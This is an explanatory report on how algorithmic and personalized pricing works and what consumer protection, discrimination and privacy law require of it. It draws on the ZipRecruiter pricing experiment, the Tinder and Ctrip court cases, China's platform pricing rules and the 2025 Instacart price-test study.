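# What consumer protection law demands of AI-set and personalized prices

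## How sellers set prices with AI, and what the law has long allowed

Personalized pricing means setting a price for a person or small group based on data about them. Before the modern era, buyers and sellers often haggled over prices. Sellers began putting price tags on consumer goods in the 1870s, according to *The Rise of Surveillance Pricing*, a January 2025 staff paper from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Price tags ended the need to bargain and most of the differences in what customers paid. Online shops can bring those differences back by basing prices on a buyer's location or history with the seller, and buyers at home cannot easily see what others pay.

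Software now does much of the work of setting prices. An AI-set price is one chosen or recommended by a learned model, meaning a program fitted to data. Such a price need not depend on the individual shopper. When it does, critics and several statutes call the practice "surveillance pricing". Nobody has a reliable count of the sellers who do this. The FTC wrote in its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) that the extent of the practice "is not well understood".

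### Four practices that look alike

Some prices change for everyone, as when a ride-hailing app charges more because rain has raised demand (Consumer Federation of America, 2026) or an airline adjusts fares to the season and fuel costs. *When Pricing Gets Personal* (Hamilton, Collins and Olsen, 2026) calls this dynamic pricing, in which sellers base prices on market data and everyone who buys at the same moment pays the same. Maryland's 2026 law on food prices, however, uses "dynamic pricing" to mean a personalized price. Electronic shelf labels add to the confusion, but they only display prices, and a store can use them without any data about its customers (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, *Surveillance Pricing*, 2026).

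In a price test, the seller randomly assigns customers to different prices and counts how many buy at each. JD Supra's *Personalized Pricing* describes Eversight, a tool owned by the grocery delivery company Instacart that lets retailers try out different prices on its platform. Two people in a randomized test may see different prices for the same eggs at the same time. The difference comes from chance rather than their data, though it looks like personalization to them.

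Other software draws on rivals' prices and may need no data about the shopper. It is a matter for antitrust law, which protects competition between sellers, because firms that share a pricing tool might stop undercutting each other. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, forbids using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade.

Only personalized pricing depends on who is buying. Its inputs may include location, browsing history, past purchases and even, FTC staff found, mouse movements on a web page. Hamilton and colleagues, drawing on the same staff work, note that a seller can leave the listed price unchanged and instead withhold a coupon from regular customers who would buy anyway, or list expensive products first for certain shoppers.

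Sellers can also combine these practices. A randomized test is often how a seller learns what to charge each customer later.

### From data to a displayed price

In 2015, Dubé and Misra built a complete personalized pricing system for ZipRecruiter, a website that matches employers with job seekers, and tested it on real customers (*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, 2022). These customers were small employers buying a monthly subscription, but a shop selling to households would go through much the same steps.

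The system's data came from registration questions that each new employer answered about its location, its line of business, the job on offer and the job's benefits. Dubé and Misra turned twelve of these items into 133 yes-or-no variables. They used no cookies or other tracking.

Next came a demand model, a formula for the chance that a particular customer will buy at a particular price. To fit one, ZipRecruiter ran a price test. Over about a month, 7,867 prospective customers each saw one of ten monthly prices, from $19 to $399; the usual price was $99. At $19, 36% of them bought. At $99 the share was 24%, and at $399 it was 11%. Dubé and Misra then fitted a standard equation in which the probability of purchase at price p is

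e^(a + bp) / (1 + e^(a + bp)).

Here a stands for how much the customer wants the service at all, and b, normally negative, for how strongly price puts the customer off. Both depend on the 133 variables. The fitting method discards variables that add little. When Dubé and Misra repeated it 100 times on reweighted data, the model kept between 58 and 188 terms, so the selection varied even for one data set.

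A price optimizer then searches for the price with the highest expected profit, which is the margin on a sale multiplied by the chance of making it. Serving one more subscriber cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so the optimizer maximized revenue. The best single price for everyone was $327, while personalized prices ranged from $126 to $6,292.

No customer saw the $6,292 because managers first applied business rules, which are limits on the output. ZipRecruiter's managers refused to go above $499, partly because they feared resentment, and had prices rounded down to end in a nine, so that $183 became $179. The resulting price then appeared on the payment page. The company did not post its prices publicly, and Dubé and Misra expected that most customers would never learn that others paid a different price.

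In a second experiment on new customers, the personalized prices brought in $41.59 per prospect, against $37.79 at a flat $249 and $22.57 at the old $99. The gain over $99 is almost certainly real, but the gain over $249 is less certain (p = 0.069).

### One thermometer, two prices

An invented example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. A shop sells a baby thermometer that costs it $12 per unit. Its software estimates a ceiling, V, on what a given shopper might pay, and treats every amount between zero and V as equally likely to be that shopper's true limit. The chance of a sale at price p is then 1 − p/V. With c as the unit cost, expected profit is

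(p − c)(1 − p/V).

A higher price widens the margin and lowers the chance of a sale. The two effects balance where the derivative, 1 − (2p − c)/V, equals zero, which gives

p = (V + c)/2.

Suppose one shopper arrived from a price-comparison site, and the software estimates V at $28. The price is (28 + 12)/2 = $20. Another shopper's account shows regular orders of newborn diapers, and the software estimates V at $40, so the price is (40 + 12)/2 = $26.

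The thermometer costs the shop $12 in both cases, so the whole $6 gap comes from the two estimates. Under this formula, each extra dollar of cost raises the price by 50 cents, so a difference in cost could explain the gap only if the second shopper cost $12 more to serve.

If the shop had to charge both shoppers the same, its best price would be about $22.47. Its expected profit from the pair would be $6.66, against $7.19 with personalized prices, so personalization raises expected profit by about 8%. It can be hard to say whether a personalized price is an increase or a discount, because that depends on the price it is compared with, called the baseline price, and the seller usually has some freedom in choosing it. The second shopper pays $3.53 more than the common price and $6 more than the first shopper. But if the shop advertises the thermometer at $26 and sends the first shopper a $6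 coupon, it can claim that nobody paid an increase. Rhodes and Zhou (2024) note in *Personalized Pricing and Competition* that firms often deliver personalized prices as emailed or in-app discounts to avoid a backlash.

### Why different prices are usually lawful

US law does not generally require sellers to charge everyone the same price. In its guidance for businesses, the FTC describes price discrimination, the economists' term for charging buyers different prices for the same thing, as "generally lawful". In its 2026 proposal, the agency concedes that Congress has not given it authority to prohibit personalized pricing in all circumstances.

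One federal statute, the Robinson-Patman Act, deals with price discrimination by name. Congress passed it in 1936 to protect small grocers from the buying power of chain stores, particularly the Great Atlantic & Pacific Tea Company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Discriminatory Pricing and the Robinson-Patman Act*. A claim requires sales of goods, not services, of like grade and quality to at least two buyers at around the same time. At least one sale must normally cross a state line, and there must be a reasonable possibility of injury to competition.

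The Act covers goods sold for use or consumption as well as for resale, so its text does not exclude household buyers. In practice, the competition requirement does. Two parents buying thermometers are not business competitors, so the one who paid $26 has lost money but no competitive position. If a wholesaler sold the same thermometer to a chain for $12 and to the pharmacy next door for $14, the pharmacy might well have a claim. Consumer prices could also fall under the Act if a seller used below-cost prices in one area to damage its own rivals.

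A seller accused under the Act can argue that the price difference reflects its costs of manufacture, sale or delivery, or that it lowered a price in good faith to meet a competitor's. When the Congressional Research Service reviewed the Act in 2009, the Justice Department had never enforced it, the FTC had enforced it only sporadically, and a federal commission had recently recommended its repeal. New state laws on grocery prices include versions of the cost defense.

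Consumer protection, privacy and discrimination law all limit how a seller can charge two parents different prices. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices, and the states have similar statutes. The FTC reasons that shoppers expect the price on a shelf or product page to be everyone's price, so a seller who doesn't disclose personalization may mislead them. Privacy statutes restrict how the seller may collect and use personal data. Discrimination law matters where a price depends on race or another protected characteristic, either directly or through a proxy such as a postcode, which can stand in for race. Lenders and insurers, which have long priced individuals by risk, already have specific duties to tell customers the basis for worse terms.

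### Who gains and who loses

Economists measure a buyer's benefit by consumer surplus, the most the buyer would have paid minus the price. A parent who would have paid up to $30 and pays $26 has a surplus of $4. In the thermometer example, moving from the common price of $22.47 to personalized prices roughly doubles the first shopper's expected surplus, from $0.55 to $1.14, while the second shopper's falls from $3.84 to $2.45. Their combined expected surplus falls by about 18%.

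That result depends on the demand assumed. Dubé and Misra give a counterexample with six customers who value a product at $1, $2, $3, $4, $5 and $6, and a seller whose costs are close to zero. The best single price is $4, at which three customers buy, the seller earns $12, and consumers keep a surplus of $3. If the seller knew each customer's valuation exactly, it would charge that amount, earn $21 and leave consumers no surplus. But if it could only sort customers into three groups, with the $1 customer in one, the $2 and $3 customers in another, and the rest in the third, its best prices would be $1, $2 and $4. Everyone would buy, the seller would earn $17, and consumer surplus would rise to $4. Imprecise data can therefore help buyers, because the seller lowers some prices to reach people who would not have bought at the single price.

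Dubé and Misra estimated that unrestricted personalization at ZipRecruiter would cut total consumer surplus by 25% relative to the best single price of $327. Although 63% of customers would pay less, a minority with a high willingness to pay would lose more than the majority would gain. The $499 cap, which managers adopted largely for goodwill, reduced the loss to about 2%. The customers who gained tended to be smaller firms, and personalization did better than the $327 price on welfare measures that give extra weight to customers with the least surplus.

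All of these comparisons use a baseline price that ZipRecruiter had never charged. Its price at the time was $99, and every personalized price was higher. Dubé and Misra justify the baseline by arguing that a maturing company would eventually have found its profit-maximizing price. That is plausible, since a month after the first experiment ZipRecruiter raised its price to $249. But under this baseline, a customer who paid $179 counts as having saved $148, despite paying $80 more than the existing price.

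*Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in ride-hailing. It studies Liftago, a Prague app on which nearby drivers bid for each trip and the rider picks an offer, trading price against waiting time. Because riders used the app repeatedly, the researchers could estimate from 1.9 million requests how much each rider would pay to wait less. In their simulations, personalized pricing lowered consumer surplus by 2.5% compared with a uniform pricing policy chosen by the platform, and raised total surplus, which also counts drivers and the platform, by 5.2%. Even so, 62.5% of riders gained.

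Consumers lost more when the simulated platform stopped passing on the drivers' bids and set uniform, profit-maximizing prices itself. This step used no personal data and cut consumer surplus by 36%. Buchholz and colleagues also tested prices that varied with the driver's arrival time but not with the rider. These prices captured about two-thirds of the extra profit that the platform could make by knowing each rider's impatience, and riders were better off than under uniform pricing. These simulated results depend on the model of how drivers would respond.

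Both studies concern a seller with a good deal of freedom to set its price. Rhodes and Zhou work out when competition changes the answer. They start from a textbook case with two sellers at opposite ends of a street and shoppers spread evenly between them. Production costs nothing, and each shopper would pay $1 to avoid walking the full length of the street. If each seller must post one price, both charge $1. Now suppose both sellers know where every shopper lives and can charge each a different price. For someone a quarter of the way along, the far seller will cut its price to zero, and the near seller can charge only 50 cents, the value of the shorter walk. No shopper pays more than before, and both sellers earn less.

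This favorable result holds only if everyone buys something. Rhodes and Zhou show that when costs are high or few firms compete, many people buy nothing, and personalized pricing can then raise profits and reduce consumer surplus. Part of the reason is that some customers value only one of the products above its cost, and a firm that knows this can charge them what a monopolist would. Consumers may do worst when only some firms hold the data. This case matters because a large platform is likely to know far more about shoppers than a small shop does. The model assumes that firms with data know shoppers' preferences perfectly, which no real firm can.

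According to the FTC's summary of this research, personalized pricing probably raises profits and helps some consumers while hurting others. The FTC adds that consumers become less likely to benefit as the practice grows more sophisticated, but the evidence for this is mixed. Dubé and Misra found several cases in which forbidding ZipRecruiter to use certain data would have left customers with even less surplus than full personalization. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) offers a method for measuring such effects after the fact. It uses a monopolist's prices and quantities over two periods to work out which changes in consumer surplus are consistent with the data.

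### What a law can ask a seller to explain

Because personalized pricing hurts some shoppers and helps others, much lawmaking has focused on what sellers must disclose or be able to prove. These duties differ more than their wording suggests. *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a September 2026 survey by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes most of the state rules in the table below.

| What the law asks for | For the $26 thermometer | Where it appears |
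|---|---|---|
| The fact of personalization | An algorithm set this price using your personal data. | New York's price label |
| The data used | The data were your past orders. | The FTC's 2026 proposal |
| The reason for this person's price | Your diaper orders led the software to estimate that you would pay up to $40. | Notices that lenders must already give |
| Whether the price went up | Without your data the price would have been $22.47. | Connecticut's label, from July 2027 |
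| A justification for the difference | You cost more to serve. (Untrue here.) | Cost exceptions in Maryland and New Jersey |
| Proof that certain data played no part | Neither your race nor a proxy for it affected the price. | Needed to show compliance with Maryland's limits on protected-class data |

A price notice, a statement that a price was personalized, is the easiest of these to supply because the shop needs to know only that its pricing system uses personal data. To list the data, the shop has to inventory the system's inputs, which may mean asking the software vendor.

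A reason statement explains why a particular person got a particular price, so it has to connect that person's inputs to the model's output. Dubé and Misra thought a ZipRecruiter customer could not work out which combination of answers produced a low price. To explain a price, the company itself would have had to deal with a model whose list of relevant variables changed from one fitting to the next. One way to attempt this is feature attribution, a group of methods that divide a model's output among its inputs.

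The seller needs a baseline to say whether the price went up, and it may never have calculated one. To get the $22.47 baseline, someone would have to run the optimizer again with both shoppers treated alike. A cost justification, by contrast, comes mainly from the accounts, because the shop would have to show what each sale cost, whatever its model predicted.

Proving that data played no part in a price takes more than deleting a column. A shop can remove race from its inputs but keep the postcode, and its prices may barely change. Dubé and Misra removed one group of variables at a time from the ZipRecruiter model to see how far the distribution of prices shifted. It shifted most when they removed the state or province where the job was located.

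## Tinder and Ctrip: court cases over charging customers differently

In March 2015 the dating app Tinder launched a paid version, Tinder Plus, and priced it by age. Allan Candelore sued that May. According to his complaint, subscribers aged 30 and over paid $19.99 a month, while younger ones paid $9.99 or $14.99 for the same features. Tinder needed only a date of birth to set these prices, not a learned model, so the dispute was about whether it could justify the price gap, not which input produced it.

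### Age as a stand-in for income

Candelore relied on the Unruh Civil Rights Act, a 1959 California law that entitles everyone to equal treatment by businesses. Its list of protected traits includes sex, race, religion and disability, but not age. California courts treat the list as examples and extend the Act to similar personal characteristics. Both sides accepted that the Act forbids arbitrary age discrimination, so the court had to decide what counts as arbitrary.

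Tinder defended its pricing with market research. An executive had told a news site that younger users liked Tinder Plus just as much but had tighter budgets and "need a lower price to pull the trigger". Tinder argued that youth was a reasonable proxy for economic disadvantage. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the suit, adding that the lower price widened access and that maximizing profit was a legitimate goal.

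The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Candelore v. Tinder, Inc.* (2018). It relied on *Marina Point v. Wolfson* (1982), in which a landlord refused to rent to families with children because children are noisier than adults. The California Supreme Court ruled that a landlord could remove a disruptive tenant but could not exclude a whole class because of how its members behave on average. Under this reasoning, even a true generalization about a group does not justify worse treatment of a member it does not fit. Tinder charged people over 30 up to twice as much, including those who earned less than some younger users. Tinder offered census figures on income by age, but the judges declined to consider them because even accurate group averages could not justify the price difference.

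The court explained that cinemas may still give discounts to children and pensioners because legislators have passed laws favoring those groups, which shows a strong public policy behind the discounts. No comparable policy favors dating app users in their twenties. Tinder also could not defend its pricing as profitable, because the state's highest court had held in a 1985 case about "Ladies' Night" discounts that profit does not excuse discrimination by a business.

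Tinder could still charge different prices for a basic and a fuller version, or give a discount for paying several months in advance, because any customer could choose those terms regardless of age.

Even a seller whose system weighs dozens of facts about each shopper has a weak claim to be treating shoppers as individuals if one of those facts is age. Two shoppers with otherwise identical records would then pay different prices because of their ages, a difference the software learned from how other people of those ages behaved.

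California judges have disagreed on this. In *Javorsky v. Western Athletic Clubs* (2015), another appeals court upheld a luxury health club's discount for people aged 18 to 29. The plaintiff had census data showing that 28-year-olds earned as much as or more than people of many older ages, but the court found it sufficient that people under 30 earned less as a group. The judges in Candelore's case called *Javorsky* an outlier, and the California Supreme Court declined to review their ruling.

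### Ten years to a settlement

The 2018 ruling decided only that Candelore's allegations, if true, described a violation. Tinder then tried to settle a nearly identical federal suit, brought by a subscriber named Lisa Kim, on terms that would also have released the claims of Candelore's class. The federal trial judge approved the deal and valued it at $24 million. Half of that value came from "Super Likes", in-app tokens that Tinder normally sold for $1 each.

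In *Allison v. Tinder* (2021), the Ninth Circuit threw out the settlement. The trial judge had found *Javorsky* more persuasive than *Candelore*, but the settlement would have released claims in a case where *Candelore* was binding. The Ninth Circuit rejected a second settlement, worth $5.2 million, in December 2023, according to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Class Action Settlement in Tinder Case* (2023).

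Tinder began talks with Candelore's lawyers soon afterwards and agreed in September 2025 to pay $60.5 million. A judge gave the settlement final approval in 2026 (Mealey's, *$60M Settlement Of Tinder Age Bias Class Claims Gets Final Approval*, 2026). Tinder also agreed to end age-based prices for Californians who still had them on old subscriptions. It denied any wrongdoing, and the court had not decided in favor of either side, according to the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Class Action Notice*.

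Kralowec (2025), one of Candelore's lawyers, estimated from Tinder's records in *Amended Declaration of Kimberly A. Kralowec* that about 268,000 class members had overpaid by a total of $16.1 million. The average in a sample of 10,000 was $70.65. She was asking a judge to approve her own settlement, so she had reason to stress how generous it was. Her estimate also depends on a baseline price, presumably what younger users paid. If Tinder had been required to charge everyone the same, it might have chosen a price between what younger and older users paid, as the thermometer shop would have done at $22.47. Older users would then have lost less than $16.1 million.

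Kralowec had also planned to ask the court to reject Tinder's defenses of good faith and lack of intent, but the case settled first, so no judge ruled on them.

### Tinder's promises in Europe

European authorities focused on whether Tinder had given consumers enough information. They started from a 2022 study that found differences in the prices Tinder charged people but could not identify which variables determined them, according to EUbusiness' *Tinder pledge on clearer pricing brings end to EU probe* (2024). Consumer agencies led by those of Sweden and the Netherlands concluded that Tinder had broken EU law, which requires sellers to tell consumers when prices are personalized by automated means.

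In March 2024 Tinder promised to tell users that software personalizes their discounts and why they receive them. The Dutch regulator, ACM, said the explanation would include the factors used, such as the interest a user had shown in the paid version. Tinder also promised not to personalize prices by age without telling consumers beforehand, and ACM reported that Tinder had already stopped doing so.

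So Tinder's promise in Europe still allows age-based prices if the company clearly tells customers about them. In California, a notice would not have helped, because the Unruh Act prohibits the age-based price itself.

### Ctrip and the hotel room

In July 2020 a customer named Hu booked a lake-view room at a Hilton hotel through the Chinese travel site Ctrip, owned by Trip.com Group. She was a "diamond" member, which Ctrip advertised as giving hotel discounts of up to 15%. She paid 2,889 yuan, but the hotel's invoice at checkout listed the price as 1,377.63 yuan.

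Sun (孙) describes what happened next in *《财经法规与职业道德》课程思政优秀案例设计书*, a teaching case for a Chinese university course. Ctrip told Hu that a supplier on its platform had bought the room for 15% less than the hotel's price of 1,621 yuan because it paid early. Ctrip offered to refund 1,268 yuan, the difference between 1,621 and what she had paid. Hu sued, arguing that Ctrip had used her personal data to profile her and quoted her a high price as a result.

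She won in a district court in Shaoxing in July 2021 and again on appeal. The award was 6,045.48 yuan, or about $950, according to Caixin's *Trip.com Loses Lawsuit Over Undisclosed Third-Party Bookings* (2022). This was the full price difference of 1,511.37 yuan plus three times that amount as a penalty for fraud. Some reports give a total of nearly 4,800 yuan, which leaves out the 1,268 yuan that Ctrip had offered to refund.

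Sixth Tone's *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More* (2026) notes that people often cite the case as the first in which a Chinese court recognized price discrimination based on big data. Sun reports narrower reasoning, in which Ctrip committed fraud by misleading Hu about the seller and the price. A reseller had reserved rooms at no cost and offered them at about double the price. Ctrip had not clearly marked the listing as a third party's or supervised the markup, and its advertising had led Hu to trust that its prices were no higher than the hotel's own. Sun mentions no finding that Ctrip had used Hu's data to set the price of 2,889 yuan, and other visitors may have seen the same price.

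Hu also wanted to use the app without accepting its privacy policy. The district court ordered Ctrip to allow this or to stop collecting unnecessary data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trip.com ordered to make exception to privacy policy in lawsuit*. Sun also reports a ruling that it would be too harsh to make Ctrip serve people who gave it no personal information, so the order was apparently overturned on appeal.

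A smaller case shows how hard it is for a customer to prove that a price was personalized. In July 2018 Liu Quan ordered a tuna sandwich and a drink through the delivery app Meituan and paid a delivery fee of 4.1 yuan. Thirteen minutes later another user ordered the same meal from the same restaurant to the same office and paid 3.1 yuan. Liu sued and lost in two courts. The judges reasoned that the orders also differed in time, and Meituan adjusts its fees as demand changes. Liu could not see what fee someone else would have been charged at the moment he ordered, though Meituan could have calculated it.

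### China's rules on differential prices

China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021, between the two rulings in Hu's case. Article 24 requires automated decisions that use personal data to be transparent and their results to be fair, and it bars companies from using them to give people unreasonably different prices or other terms. When such a decision significantly affects someone's rights, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by software alone.

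Article 24 is much wider than the Unruh Act because it does not require a customer to belong to a protected group. The two thermometer shoppers could rely on it even if they were the same age, sex and race. Its weakness is that it does not define "unreasonably". China's 2021 antitrust guidelines for platforms give some idea of what might count as reasonable. They let a dominant platform defend a price difference as a short introductory offer for new users or as a random discount under fair rules.

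Regulators have since written more specific rules. In January 2026 they announced measures that forbid platforms from using profiling to offer users different prices, according to Sixth Tone. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络交易平台规则监督管理办法* (2025), in force since February 2026, requires platforms to write and enforce their terms openly and fairly. It covers user agreements and privacy rules, the kind of terms Hu objected to.

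Further rules on platform prices took effect on April 10, 2026. According to Allen & Gledhill's *China's new internet platform pricing rules*, they bar charging different prices for the same item under equivalent conditions because of a consumer's willingness to pay, preferences or habits "without adequate transparency". The $26 thermometer price is based on an estimate of willingness to pay drawn from buying habits, so a shop that hid this would break the rule. A shop that explained it clearly might comply with the April rules but still have to defend the price difference as reasonable under Article 24.

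Enforcement may miss less visible ways of charging customers differently. Guo Ru, a product manager at a Chinese internet company, told Sixth Tone that platforms would probably stop showing different prices for the same item, because customers can prove it with screenshots. She expected platforms to give customers different coupons instead.

### When no protected trait is an input

Tinder openly used age to set prices. Most pricing software has no field for race or religion, but its prices can still differ between groups. US law distinguishes intentional discrimination from discriminatory effect. Intentional discrimination means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, even without hostility. The bars that held Ladies' Nights, for example, only wanted more customers. A rule has a discriminatory effect when it ignores the trait but still burdens one group more than another.

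Using a proxy for race, such as postcode, can lead to a claim of intentional discrimination or of discriminatory effect. The discrimination is intentional if a manager picks postcodes because they track race. If a model fitted to sales data gives weight to postcodes and nobody chose them for that reason, the complaint is about effect.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men look at the thermometer, and the software offers it at $26 to anyone who has ordered newborn diapers and at $20 to everyone else. If 40 of the women and 10 of the men have ordered diapers, the women see an average price of $22.40 and the men $20.60. The women's average is $1.80 higher even though the software has no record of anyone's sex and offers the same price to a woman and a man with the same orders.

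The shop would have a good answer to a claim of sex discrimination under the Unruh Act. In *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors* (1991), two women challenged a landlord who required tenants to earn three times the rent, partly because the rule excluded more women than men. The California Supreme Court held that the Act covers only intentional discrimination, so the shop could defend itself by showing its list of inputs and its reasons for choosing them. But diaper orders also identify parents, and *Marina Point* was about a landlord who turned away families with children. A parent could make a stronger argument that the shop deliberately charges families more.

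A seller has to prove more under an effects test, which US courts have applied mainly to jobs and housing. Once the plaintiff shows that a practice burdens a group, the defendant must show that the practice serves a legitimate need. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less harmful practice that would serve the same need. For the thermometer shop, one alternative is to charge these 200 shoppers a single price of about $21.14, which would remove the gap and cut expected profit by about 6% under the earlier demand formula.

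It is harder to say whether that 6% is a legitimate need. A lender can argue that an input predicts default, which costs it money, but the diaper orders predict only who will accept a higher price. The California Court of Appeal refused to let profit excuse intentional discrimination but did not have to consider discriminatory effects. If extra revenue always counted as a legitimate need, an effects test would forbid almost nothing in pricing, because an optimizer uses an input only when it raises revenue.

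The shop should also test whether the diaper orders are a proxy for sex. Suppose its price test at $26 found that 17% of diaper buyers bought the thermometer, against 11% of other shoppers. If splitting the results by sex shows that 20% of women and 5% of men bought it, whether or not they had ordered diapers, then the orders did not improve the prediction once sex was known. They raised the software's estimate only because most diaper buyers were women. If diaper buyers had instead bought it more often than other shoppers of the same sex, the orders would help predict purchases even when sex was known, though the $1.80 gap would remain.

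To run this test, the shop must know or estimate each shopper's sex. Many sellers have no records of shoppers' race or religion, and a seller that deletes sensitive data like this makes the test harder to run.

Maryland's 2026 law on food prices restricts personalized prices and limits the use of protected-class data, meaning data about traits that the law protects from discrimination. Even if a grocer never asks about a customer's religion, regular purchases of halal meat or Passover foods can reveal it. If the limit covers only recorded religion, the grocer complies by not recording it. If it also covers data that reveal religion indirectly, the grocer has to check its purchase histories too, and show that the price would have been the same without those purchases in the data.

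To defend against a claim like Candelore's, a merchant must produce its list of inputs and its reasons for choosing them. If the inputs include a protected trait, it must also cite a law that favors the group paying less. For a claim like Hu's, it needs records of who set the price and what other customers saw at the same moment. Under a rule on effects or proxies, it also needs average prices by group, a test of the suspect inputs and a justification for any remaining gap.

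## Instacart's price tests

Liu lost his case against Meituan partly because 13 minutes separated the two orders he compared. A study of the American grocery delivery platform Instacart avoided that problem by having shoppers fill identical carts at the same time. The think tank Groundwork Collaborative carried out the study with Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, and the journalism organization More Perfect Union, and they published it on December 9, 2025.

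### Same store, same time

The researchers ran five tests in September 2025, at three Safeway and two Target stores in Seattle; Washington, D.C.; Saint Paul; and North Canton, Ohio. In four of the tests, volunteers joined an hour-long video call, chose the same store on Instacart and added the same 18 to 20 items to their carts. They sent in screenshots of the prices without buying anything. Safeway shoppers selected pickup, and Target shoppers entered the store's address, so delivery could not affect the prices. For the fifth test, the volunteers sat together in a conference room about a mile from a Safeway in Washington, D.C. Prices varied there just as they had on the video calls, so the shoppers' locations probably do not explain the results.

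The researchers could use data from only 193 of the 437 people who reported prices. Others had missed an item, picked the wrong size or chosen the wrong store. Losing more than half the responses would matter a lot for estimating what share of Instacart's customers pay each price, and the volunteers were not a representative sample anyway. It matters much less for showing that several prices existed at once, because two good screenshots can prove that.

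About 74% of the items appeared at more than one price, and some at five. Among the items that varied, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the widest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Washington Safeway cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. Whole baskets varied less, by about 7% on average, because few shoppers got the highest or lowest price on everything.

| Store | Lowest basket total reported | Highest basket total reported | Gap |
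|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Safeway, Washington (first store) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington (second store) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |
| Target, North Canton | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |

In November, 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found similar differences at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

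### The $1,200 estimate

The study's best-known estimate is that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. Groundwork Collaborative started from Instacart's estimate that groceries cost $363 per person per month, or $17,424 a year for four adults. Seven percent of that is about $1,220.

This figure assumes that one household gets the highest basket total on every shopping trip for a year and another gets the lowest. The researchers recorded each basket once, so they could not tell whether a shopper who saw high prices one day would see them again the next week. If Instacart drew new prices for each test, a household's high and low totals would largely average out. Instacart also objected, fairly, that the researchers had extrapolated from short tests of one unusual basket to a whole year.

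The estimate also uses the lowest price as its baseline. Instacart said that "most customers see the standard price" and that the tests moved some prices up and others down. At the Seattle Safeway, for example, 8% of shoppers saw Wheat Thins at $3.99, 8% at $4.31, 22% at $4.69 and 62% at $4.89. The average was about $4.73, which is 74 cents more than the lowest price. But if the standard price was $4.89, the test lowered the average by 16 cents.

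Gardner and Gedye (2026) answered Instacart in *Same Cart, Different Price*, a slide presentation of the results, by pointing out that 92% of shoppers paid more than the lowest price. Both statements can be true. The 92% comes from the Seattle store, where House Oversight Democrats (2025) counted 39 baskets in a letter to Instacart, so about three shoppers got the lowest total. The $1,200 is best read as an upper limit on what the measured differences could cost a household. The study cannot show what the tests cost the average customer, because nobody outside Instacart and its retailers knows what the prices would have been without them.

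### How Eversight tested prices

The prices came from tests that retailers could run with software from Eversight, which Instacart bought in 2022 for $59 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Instacart shuts down dynamic AI pricing experiments following scrutiny of its tests* (2025). Instacart advertised that the software could raise a store's sales by 1% to 3% and the profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%. Instacart told retailers on its website that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment" and that the small price changes added up to "an orthogonal array of data points".

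An orthogonal array is a way of testing many prices with few groups of shoppers. Suppose a store wants to try a low and a high price for cereal, crackers and eggs. Testing every combination would take eight price lists, but four are enough:

| Price list | Cereal | Crackers | Eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | low | low | low |
| B | low | high | high |
| C | high | low | high |
| D | high | high | low |

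Each product is expensive on two lists and cheap on the other two. To learn how shoppers respond to the cereal price, the store compares sales on lists C and D with sales on A and B. The cracker and egg prices balance out in that comparison. The software can then estimate how sensitive shoppers are to each product's price and recommend new prices.

A design like this would explain why nearly all the Saint Paul shoppers in the study fell into one of seven groups, with everyone in a group seeing the same price for every item. If the software had drawn each price separately, the shoppers would have seen far more combinations. The groups with high totals also had low prices on some items, as list D does. One shopper with the cheapest basket saw the highest prices for peanut butter and carrots.

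A company can plan a price list carefully even if it assigns shoppers to that list at random. Fortune's *Instacart may be jacking up your grocery prices using AI* (2025) reports that Costco accidentally sent Consumer Reports an email it had exchanged with Instacart that used the term "smart rounding" for the practice.

### Instacart's defense

Instacart replied in a blog post that the tests assigned customers to groups at random, by product category and store location. It said that neither it nor its partners used personal, demographic or behavioral data to set item prices. It also said that only ten retailers, all of which already charged more online than in their stores, had run such tests.

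The study's data are consistent with this. The researchers asked volunteers about their age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart, then compared average prices between groups. They also used regressions to estimate the effect of each trait while holding the others constant, and compared shoppers looking at the same product. Every difference was small and not statistically significant.

Finding no link does not rule out personalized pricing. The regressions did not cover everyone, because the researchers had not asked the Safeway volunteers about their shopping history. They could also test only the traits that the surveys asked about. An auditor who surveyed the thermometer shop's customers about age and income, but not about diapers, could easily miss the rule that set their prices.

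Critics had some reason to doubt Instacart. Gardner and Gedye note that its patents describe grouping shoppers by purchase history, age, gender and income, and that the company obtained data from the brokers Acxiom and Epsilon. Instacart said the patents used "overly broad language to preserve optionality". A patent shows what a company has considered doing, so it doesn't establish what the software did in September 2025. Instacart acknowledged that food brands advertising on the platform could use behavioral data to decide who got discounts.

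Instacart itself set the prices for Target's products, despite its claim that retailers set their own prices. Target was the retailer in two of the five tests, and it told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added an amount to cover its own costs, and that it had been testing how much to add.

### The investigations

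On December 17, 2025, Reuters reported that the FTC had sent Instacart a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for records. The demand sought information about Eversight, according to Inside Retail's *FTC reportedly probing Instacart's controversial AI pricing tool*, and Instacart's shares fell about 10% in after-hours trading. The FTC would not confirm the investigation but said it was "disturbed by what we have read in the press". The agency had not filed a complaint when the law firm McCarter & English reviewed the matter in *FTC Investigates Instacart's Eversight AI Pricing Tool*.

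The next day Instacart agreed to refund $60 million in a separate FTC case. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, that case was about advertising "free" delivery and charging customers for a membership without their informed consent, not about price tests.

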